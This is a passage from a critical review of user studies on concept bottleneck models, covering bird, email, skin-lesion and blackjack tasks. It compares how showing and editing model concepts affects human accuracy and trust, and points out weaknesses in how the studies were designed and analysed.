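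Bogani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CBMs can improve on support without explanations. Their overall result for this comparison comes from the bird study, after they excluded the 30 of 86 people who could change concepts but never did. The remaining participants were right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for those who saw only the predicted class ($p = 0.049$). Those who remained may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study, but care may matter more when people have to look for small details in a photograph.

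Explanations would be most useful if they protected people from the model's mistakes. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the predicted class. The bird study did not replicate this result. Its overall accuracies imply that people were right about roughly 69% of the misclassified birds when they worked alone, 55% when they saw the predicted class, 50% when they saw fixed concepts, and 60% when they could change the concepts. These differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that a wrong prediction can mislead people even when they can see the concepts.

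Participants tended to change the concepts that were incorrect. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the incorrect concepts and 5% of the correct ones, so most errors went uncorrected. They correctly identified 88% of the birds for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. For emails, where the concepts are more subjective, changing a concept made no difference to accuracy.

Average trust in the model did not differ significantly between the kinds of support. But people who had changed concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the predicted class to agree that the model would outperform a human novice. Seeing the model's errors may have lowered their opinion of it.

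The bird study gave the CBM favourable conditions, because Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. M-CBM's bird model has far more species and concepts, and nobody checked its labels for every photograph. With more possible species, people might be more willing to use the model's help, but they would also have more concepts to check.

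### Clinicians with a skin-lesion classifier

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested a CBM with 12 doctors and trainees who had expertise in dermatology. Each participant classified ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, which all participants could adjust with sliders, and half of them also saw heat maps. The model classified seven of the ten images correctly.

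Seven of the clinicians made a total of 93 corrections, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. Clinicians were right 78.6% of the time if they made corrections and 78.0% if they did not. Those with heat maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the others, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance. The corrections often made the concept scores more accurate without improving the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the concepts differently from the clinicians.

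Furby and colleagues also found signs of misplaced trust. When clinicians made no corrections, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right about only 70% of the images. When clinicians made corrections, they had agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. The researchers take this to mean that corrections help people trust the model about as much as its accuracy warrants. But clinicians could also be making corrections because they already doubt the diagnosis. The statistical test also seems to have treated all 120 diagnoses as independent, although only 12 people made them.

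This is weak evidence for medical use. Bogani and colleagues point out that no clinicians worked without the model or saw only its predicted class, so the study cannot show whether the model or its concepts helped.

Furby and colleagues did include such comparisons in a second study, in which 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a model that recognised the cards. Players who saw the model's concepts made better moves than those who saw only its advice. Their accuracy was 91.0% compared with 84.6% when the model was right about 99% of the time, and 81.4% compared with 78.1% when it was right about 81% of the time. Being able to change the concepts brought no significant further gain.

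In Furby and colleagues' study, players agreed with the model more often when they changed concepts (86.7%) than when they did not (77.1%), which the researchers see as a sign of too much trust. But the researchers counted a move as agreement if it matched the model's advice either before or after the changes, which gave players who changed concepts more chances to agree. Those players agreed with the original advice 76.7% of the time, almost the same rate as players who made no changes.
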